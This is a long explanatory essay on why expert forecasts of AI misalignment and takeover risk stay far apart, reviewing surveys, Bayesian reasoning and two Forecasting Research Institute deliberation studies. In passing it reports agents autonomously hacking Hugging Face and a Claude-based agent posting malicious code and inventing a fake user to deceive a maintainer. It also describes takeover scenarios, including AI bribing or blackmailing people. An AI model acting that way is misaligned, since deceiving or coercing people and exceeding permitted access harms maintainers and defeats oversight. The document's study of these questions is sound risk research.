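# Why expert disagreement about AI misalignment risk survives structured deliberation

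## The disagreement and the ways of putting it to experts

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Some researchers expect that sufficiently capable misaligned systems would take control of the world from humans and might kill everyone. Others think this so unlikely that they see no point in estimating its probability. Among those who do, the highest estimates are at least a hundred times the lowest. Since 2022 several research groups have worked on the disagreement by having people from both sides exchange forecasts and arguments under set rules, sometimes for months, but the gap has barely narrowed.

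### Where people stood in 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals run things on Earth, as humans do now, and nobody who wanted to stop them could. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives the full definition. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers continue at full speed.

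Plenty of people in the field give figures of that size, usually over longer periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes to about 50%, writing in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", which is slang for a person's probability of an AI disaster. (What exactly the 25% refers to is a question of its own, and comes up again below.)

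Panels of experts give much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast large risks, surveyed its standing panel in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

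A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%, the median is 2%, although the average is nearly 15%. The median would still be 2% if the highest answer rose to 99%, so a low median is compatible with a minority who think the risk is high. The median also depends a good deal on who is asked and what the question is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Humanity could be disempowered with everyone still alive, which would not count under the panel's question.

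The sceptics mostly decline to give numbers. Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", a judgement he repeats in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes many AI risks seriously but rejects the risk of extinction. He argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if machines were superintelligent and had the motive, someone would have to explain how they would kill every human, and he has never seen a good explanation.

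Differences in definition explain some of the gap between the forecasts, but much of it remains. The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from leading AI models, and in September 2026 the median of four models for an AI-caused global catastrophe within twelve months was 0.01%. Christiano's one-year figure is about 10%, a thousand times as high, but it is for a takeover, which people might survive. If only one takeover in ten would kill a tenth of humanity, his figure would fall to 1%. That is still a hundred times the models' median and more than three times the 0.3% that the median human expert gave for the whole period to 2030.

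### Three probabilities inside one number

A person's probability for a claim is their credence in it: someone who would think it fair to stake one dollar against three on rain tomorrow has a credence of 25% in rain. Talk of "doom" tends to run together credences in three claims:

- that advanced AI will be misaligned;
- that misaligned AI, if it comes, will lead to a catastrophe;
- that AI will cause a catastrophe by any route, including people who use an obedient system to build a biological weapon.

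Judging the claim about what misaligned AI would lead to requires a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption of another. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 10% if AI progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Two forecasters could accept both numbers and still disagree about the overall risk because they expect different speeds of progress. If rapid and slow are the only possibilities, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress 90% likely would put the overall probability of catastrophe at 9.2%, while one who thinks it 10% likely would put it at 2.8%.

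The three credences fit together like this:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe through misalignment, given misaligned) + P(catastrophe by other routes alone)

Two people can both put the total risk of catastrophe at 5% for different reasons. One thinks misalignment has a 50% chance of happening and an 8% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, then adds 1 percentage point for other routes. The other thinks misalignment has a 5% chance of happening and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, then adds 4 points for terrorists and wars. A survey that recorded only the total would show them agreeing, even though their estimates of the chance of misalignment differ tenfold.

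This matters because most of the studies ask for the total. Someone whose total is 5% can't consistently give more than 5% to a catastrophe of that kind through misalignment, but the total implies almost nothing about how likely misalignment itself is. A person could be nearly certain that advanced AI will be misaligned, expect the result to be expensive and humiliating but rarely deadly, and still answer 5%.

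The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the threshold for a catastrophic outcome in the Delphi study of 272 AI experts is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one in eight thousand people, while the forecasting panel's threshold is one in ten. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later the Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in careful question wording, cited the same remark as a 25% chance of human extinction.

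Separating the claims also shows where each sceptic disagrees. Marcus doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, but he objects mainly to the step from hostile machines to human extinction. LeCun objects to an earlier step. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun thinks that in this and similar incidents the agents did what people had asked of them, in badly designed enclosures. Christiano, in Toronto, described an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then invented a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. He thought this showed systems learning to game the people who grade them. LeCun and Christiano were discussing different incidents, but it is hard to imagine either accepting the other's interpretation.

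### Odds, evidence and track records

Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The choice of scale affects how large a change of mind appears. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% and a worried person who goes from 20% to 19.1% have both moved 0.9 percentage points, but the sceptic's odds have risen about tenfold while the worried person's have fallen by about 6%.

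Odds also make it easy to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator catches a new model lying to its testers, and this discovery is 60% likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 20% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who began at 25% (1 to 3) moves to 3 to 3, which is 50%. Someone who began at 1% (1 to 99) moves to 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. Both have responded correctly, and they agree about what the evidence means. The gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 47, but the ratio between their odds is still 33 to 1.

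Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about five of them happen and poorly calibrated if twenty do. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every week, but nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, which is a large part of why it is so hard to know whom to believe.

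### Ways of asking

One option is to let people argue in public. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker refused, saying that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and dominance, and that bets should be on verifiable predictions. In November he published a long essay instead, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). His complaint about debates is fair, and people who design elicitations (procedures for obtaining people's probabilities and their reasons) largely share it.

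In the Delphi method, organisers question experts anonymously over several rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's. They hope to reach agreement that doesn't depend on who is senior or most forceful. In the classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, organisers aim for accuracy by testing experts on questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and giving more weight to those who do well. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a joint project and agree in advance what evidence would be relevant to their dispute, so that they at least have a test they both accept.

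A method can meet its own standard for success and fail the standards of the other methods. A Delphi panel might converge on a wrong answer. Cooke's weights can produce an accurate combined forecast from experts who still disagree as much as before, since the calculation doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. Two opponents might finish an adversarial collaboration with their credences unchanged, but having learned which observation five years later should change one of their minds.

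### Why anyone would expect agreement

Other people's opinions are evidence. If two friends read the same thermometer and one gets 20 degrees and the other 35, at least one of them has misread it, and each has some reason to suspect their own reading. Researchers who respect each other and have read the same papers about AI seem to be in a similar position when they disagree.

The mathematician Robert Aumann made this idea precise in 1976. Suppose two people have a common prior, so they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information, and both update by Bayes' theorem, perhaps on quite different private information. Suppose also that their current credences in some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two credences must then be equal, so the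 two people cannot "agree to disagree".

To prove this, suppose that Anna's credence is 20%, Ben's is 5%, and both facts are common knowledge. In every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between them, Anna's private information must lead her to 20%, since otherwise her 20% would not be common knowledge. Her possible states of information divide these situations into separate groups. The claim has probability 20% within each group, so it has probability 20% across all of them. The same reasoning with Ben's information gives 5% across the same situations. But Anna and Ben share a prior, and one prior can't assign a claim both 20% and 5% on the same assumptions, so the case is impossible.

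John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach that state by taking turns announcing their credences, each updating on what they hear. If each has only finitely many possible states of information, they arrive at the same credence after finitely many rounds, even if they never explain their reasons. In theory, this procedure is a rather bare version of a Delphi study.

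Real experts don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the common prior is probably the one they are furthest from satisfying. Hinton points out that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and someone who starts from that observation will be worried before looking at any experiments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Both camps can read the same evaluation report, but they bring different priors to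 it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect people with different priors to ever agree.

Experts' credences are not common knowledge either, especially in public debate. Readers can't know Amodei's credence in extinction if they can't tell whether he has stated one. They may also doubt that the stated numbers are sincere, suspecting experts of either overstating or understating the risk. LeCun thinks many people in AI safety have an agenda. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

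Another assumption is that everyone reasons as a Bayesian and takes everyone else to be one. Anna moves towards Ben's 5% only because she thinks he reasoned soundly from information she lacks. Marcus sees little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works outside their technical specialty, including war, so he learns little from their numbers. Pinker's objection is more fundamental, since he calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026). If he is right, such estimates are not credences that others could update on.

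The organisers of a study can do a fair amount to establish common knowledge. They can fix a single definition of the event, collect estimates privately, and show everyone the results. They can also choose participants with good forecasting records, which gives each side some reason to take the other's estimates seriously. But they cannot give participants a common prior. At most, they can give them time, and perhaps a financial incentive, to explain where their own priors came from.

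## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the chances of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes, and tried to change each other's minds. Two of the organisers, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had noticed that most estimates in circulation came from individuals, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, whose table of personal guesses in *The Precipice* was widely cited. As far as Karger could find, nobody had put the same carefully worded questions about all these risks to a large group of experts.

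On the questions where participants disagreed most at the start, such as extinction from AI by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end. The organisers had expected deliberation to bring people to similar probabilities, Morris recalls in a piece written with the institute about its plans for later tournaments.

### Who took part and how they argued

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two totals, but the tables in the same write-up contain forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.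 *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* also counts 89 superforecasters in a survey before the tournament.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to research groups, university departments and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One notice, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 222*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for about three hours of work a week over a few months. Hundreds of people applied, and two analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

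Karger described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first gave their probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next, they merged these teams across the two groups for another round of argument and revision. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise once more. The expert teams included people from different fields, so an AI researcher might spend the second stage discussing extinction with climate scientists.

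The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy, who used its results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Every participant had to forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers took about six months to write the definitions, and the one for an AI catastrophe ran to three pages.

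In the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants that they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and on the persuasiveness of their reasons. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. (This is an imperfect measure of persuasion, since people can find a comment useful and still leave their own forecast where it was.)

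### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Tournament organisers can pay the most accurate forecasters when a question resolves within a few years, but they can't wait until 2100 to do so, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They made a case for intersubjective metrics, which compare a person's answers with other people's judgements instead of with events.

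The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all questions about dates after 2030. On each question, participants gave their own probability and guessed the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters. Closer guesses scored higher. Suppose an AI expert thinks extinction from AI by 2100 is 20% likely, but guesses that the median AI expert will say 4% and the median superforecaster 0.5%. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%, so she would score well. Her score would be the same if her own estimate were 0.01% or 80%, because it depends only on her guesses about other people.

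The argument for the method is that careful forecasters are trying to find the truth, so studying the evidence is a good way to predict what they will say. This works best when participants have no easier way to find out, but by the later stages of the tournament they had spent months reading their teammates' forecasts and could remember them. The method also doesn't reward participants for noticing that everyone else is wrong. If the true risk is 5% and the superforecasters are going to say 0.4%, a participant scores best by guessing 0.4%.

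People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts by score gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If high reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, this pattern favours the sceptics, and there is some evidence that people with high scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people tend to assume others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants give low estimates, that assumption raises the scores of people who give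 low estimates themselves.

### The forecasts

Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Both questions covered harm from AI by any route. Hadshar gives these medians:

| By | Catastrophe, AI experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
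| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

For 2100 the experts' figure is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction.

Specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Nuclear experts gave a median probability of about 0.5% to extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100, against 0.07% among superforecasters. That ratio was almost the same as for AI, although the difference was less than half a percentage point. The ratio was far larger for engineered pathogens, with biological experts putting extinction at 1% and superforecasters at 0.01%. Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophe, and his results depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses.

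Karger doubts that specialists simply exaggerate small probabilities or that superforecasters round them down, because both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can start from a geological record of asteroid impacts, but they have nothing like it for AI.

The two groups also agreed fairly well about what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

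A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the difference in timing contributes to the disagreement. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% among the AI experts who responded and 0.225% among the superforecasters, a ratio of about nine. The organisers then asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The medians rose to 6% and 1%, so the groups still differed sixfold under the same assumption about progress. When they instead assumed an economic boom of the size just described, the ratio fell to three, which suggests that expectations about the economy account for more of the dispute than expectations about when such AI will arrive. I would not put weight on the exact ratios, because only about twenty AI experts answered and the definitions of extinction differed slightly.

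The written arguments were mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies nobody has invented yet, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. On misalignment itself, sceptics expected safety research to keep growing, with help from AI, while worried participants thought it was already falling behind.

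### How far each group moved

Between the first private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but it narrowed less in terms of odds. The experts' odds were about 13 times as high as the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times as high at the end.

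Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' view. If each side had persuaded the other a little, the superforecasters' median should have risen. Karger's summary is that "persuasion was largely a wash". Karger suggests that news about growing attention to AI safety may have lowered the experts' estimates, and such news could have lowered the superforecasters' estimates too. The narrowing of the gap is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts from people on shared teams are not.

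The two groups' forecasts about engineered pathogens diverged. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk fell about tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament, while the biological experts' rose slightly. The organisers had kept this question out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the change is weak evidence about how debate affects forecasts. The number of biological experts answering also fell from 14 to 7, so their median could have risen just because of who dropped out.

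### The bounded-rationality explanation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were boundedly rational, meaning that they reasoned with limited time and attention and took shortcuts, such as looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Forecasters who expect to learn the answer next year have a reason to resist this habit, because being wrong in public is embarrassing. That reason weakens for more distant dates, since nobody will hold forecasters to account in 2100 for a number they gave in 2022.

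Even perfect Bayesians can still disagree after deliberation if they started with different priors, so the lack of convergence is less puzzling than it sounds. To be the better explanation, bounded rationality has to account for the disagreement better than different priors do, and Karger and colleagues cite two findings in support of bounded rationality.

Strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. We would expect this pattern if the prospect of feedback restrained their short-range forecasts, but also if they sincerely believed that AI progress is exponential and becomes dangerous only late on. Karger made much the same point in the interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Since both explanations predict the pattern, it should hardly change anyone's mind about which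 is right. The short-range results didn't settle who was right about the long range either. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked them and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

Strong proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is better evidence of a bias, because their guesses could be checked against the actual forecasts and were wrong, even though they had months to learn what others thought and lost points for guessing badly. It doesn't show that a lack of prompt feedback caused the error, since people overestimate how many others share their opinions even on subjects where the facts are easy to check.

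Both findings are about the proponents, but the mechanism should affect everyone. A superforecaster who gives 0.01% for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who gives 50%, and as free to collect reassuring arguments. So even if the explanation is correct, it is no reason to prefer the lower estimates.

### Objections to the debate itself

A simpler possibility is that the two sides barely talked, as several participants said afterwards. Experts and superforecasters had already worked on the tournament for months before they met, and nobody was required to post anything. They exchanged written comments at different times of day. One participant kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind the numbers, and another wondered whether months on separate teams had made people stubborn.

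Karger accepts much of this criticism. The organisers did not schedule live discussions or assign anyone to help pairs of opponents find the source of their disagreement. In some exchanges Karger watched, a participant admitted missing an important fact and revised a forecast. In others, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the two kept arguing without progress.

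Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (about 51% versus 19%), leaving roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters at the end. The original experts included at most 32 machine learning specialists, counting everyone classed as an AI expert. A superforecaster on a mixed team may have had few chances to question someone who had built the systems under discussion. The final AI medians cover 29 or 30 AI experts, so they probably include the last forecasts of some who left before hearing much from the other side. That would make the measured change in forecasts smaller than the change among people who stayed.

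This could explain why the groups stayed so far apart, but not why they began that way, which may be partly because of who chose to take part. If it does explain why they stayed apart, a smaller group with more time and a stricter procedure should converge. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for a study designed partly to test this.

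## The 2023 exchange between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought AI might well destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought this very unlikely. They were paid to debate for eight weeks, with moderators and regular video calls. At the end, the two groups' median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 100.

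*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in December 2025. The figures below are from the much longer 2024 report.

### Who took part and what they did

The organisers chose the sceptics from the 2022 tournament, picking nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them, and the organisers found others among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Recruiting this group addressed a complaint that nobody in the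 tournament could make the best case for concern. Because the organisers chose both groups for their disagreement, the study included nobody with views in between.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. As in 2022, a catastrophe counted however AI caused it, including through people using AI to kill other people.

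The sceptics started with background reading, mainly *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' arguments. Everyone then debated on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's credence. Moderators led and recorded about 35 of these hour-long calls.

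The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. If time spent on the other side's arguments were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have changed theirs the most.

### How far the forecasts moved

| | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
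| Concerned, start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 23.4% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

(The main text of the report has 23.8% for the final concerned mean, but the individual forecasts in its appendix average 23.4%.)

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. This ratio fell by a little over a third, almost the same proportion as in the 2022 tournament, which had no moderated calls.

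Even these figures overstate how persuasive the exchange was. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and each group's median moved only because one person's forecast did. The concerned participant in that position went from 25% to 20%, explaining that the relevant people had begun taking the risk more seriously than expected. The sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about where AI development would go next. The sceptics' mean fell, so whether they moved towards the concerned group depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

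Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public reacted to AI in the months around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, not to the discussion. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures in AI made a slowdown look more achievable. Together, the three lowered their forecasts by 38 percentage points, out of 55 for the whole concerned group.

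The most worried participant credited the forum and lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, but did so because they increasingly suspected that AI might take over without immediately wiping people out. They now gave that outcome a 10% chance. A forecaster could make this change while remaining just as afraid of losing control to AI.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Some of the increases look like responses to the exchange. One sceptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold, though their final forecast was still one in a million. Raising the forecast was sound reasoning, because a person's credence today should equal the probability-weighted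 average of the credences they might have later.

The exchange had no comparison group making the same forecasts over the same two months, so the effect of the news can't be separated from the effect of taking part. Small or ambiguous changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had been through one whether it had shifted anybody's beliefs. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One of those scholars said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. The forecasters had no joint studies and could learn only from each other's arguments.

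### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a closing survey, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers into themes, so readers can compare each side's arguments with what its opponents thought those arguments were. In their tables, "alignment" means preventing misalignment.

| The sceptics' own arguments | The concerned group's summary |
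|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Several things, many unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theory, with little evidence |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other technologies |
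| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No matching theme |
| 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous | No matching theme |

| The concerned group's own arguments | The sceptics' summary |
|---|---|
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to transformative technology | Past frequencies are hard to apply to unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast | Progress is fast, often faster than predicted |
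| AI systems with different goals are likely to seek the same means, such as resources | This may be likely |
| Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives make developers incautious | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| Survival would require many things to go right | No matching theme |

The summaries are good enough to show that the sceptics had encountered the case for concern, but both groups left out important arguments. Each person could list only three arguments, so an omission doesn't prove a misunderstanding, and a few concerned participants mentioned the missing points while making others. But the concerned group's summary had no separate theme for dangerous goals or for timing, which were two of the groups' main disagreements. The sceptics left out the opposite of their own leading argument.

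The sceptics also named precaution as one of the best arguments for concern far more often than the concerned group did. According to this argument, people should guard against a disaster that would be bad enough, even if it is unlikely. A sceptic can accept this completely and keep a forecast of 0.1%.

Listing someone's arguments is easier than seeing how they reach their forecast. In one recorded call, a sceptic whom the report calls Blake said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley, from the concerned group, agreed with all of this, but both Wesley and the moderator were confused about how it fitted Blake's very low forecast. Wesley said, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that."

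Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments, but the organisers never asked everyone whether they felt understood. The organisers also judged for themselves how well the summaries matched. The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. The two groups may still have had a deeper misunderstanding that takes more than 31 hours to clear up. Some participants may also have understood the other side well but had social or professional reasons not to change their views.

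### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.) The medians for when the first such outcome might come look like this:

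| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected the danger to come this century and then mostly pass, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

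These totals are close, but the two groups feared different outcomes. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century came from outcomes that most people would survive. They gave 4% to a collapse in well-being caused by people deliberately using AI for harm, for example to run a surveillance state. They gave less than 0.1% to all forms of extinction combined, while the concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction alone was 12%.

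The forecasts for different routes to extinction also show that the groups disagreed far more about misalignment than about human misuse of AI. The concerned group's median probability of extinction through human misuse by 2100 was 0.5%, and the sceptical group's was 0.03%, a ratio of about 18. For extinction caused intentionally by an AI system, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio in the hundreds.

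The concerned group also gave a higher chance than the sceptics, 38% compared with 13.5%, to a world in 2100 with powerful AI in use and well-being above 8 out of 10. The sceptics thought a middling world more likely, or one in which people built powerful AI but didn't deploy it widely. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI will change the world this century, for better or worse.

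### Where they split

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, so the organisers asked some of them why displacement would take another 350 years. They pointed to self-driving cars, which could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that cost or political decisions might keep AI from wide use. The concerned group expected AI to speed up research on better AI, and thought displacement need not wait for robots if a system could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

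On the forum, Kim, a sceptic, argued that the world already has enough clever people to expand AI research a thousandfold but doesn't because of the cost, so artificial researchers might not speed up progress much if they cost about as much as human ones. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are scarce and slow to train, and that AI models able to do the same work would cost far less. Kim answered that Google could afford to hire more researchers and chose not to, so it evidently didn't think the returns were high enough.

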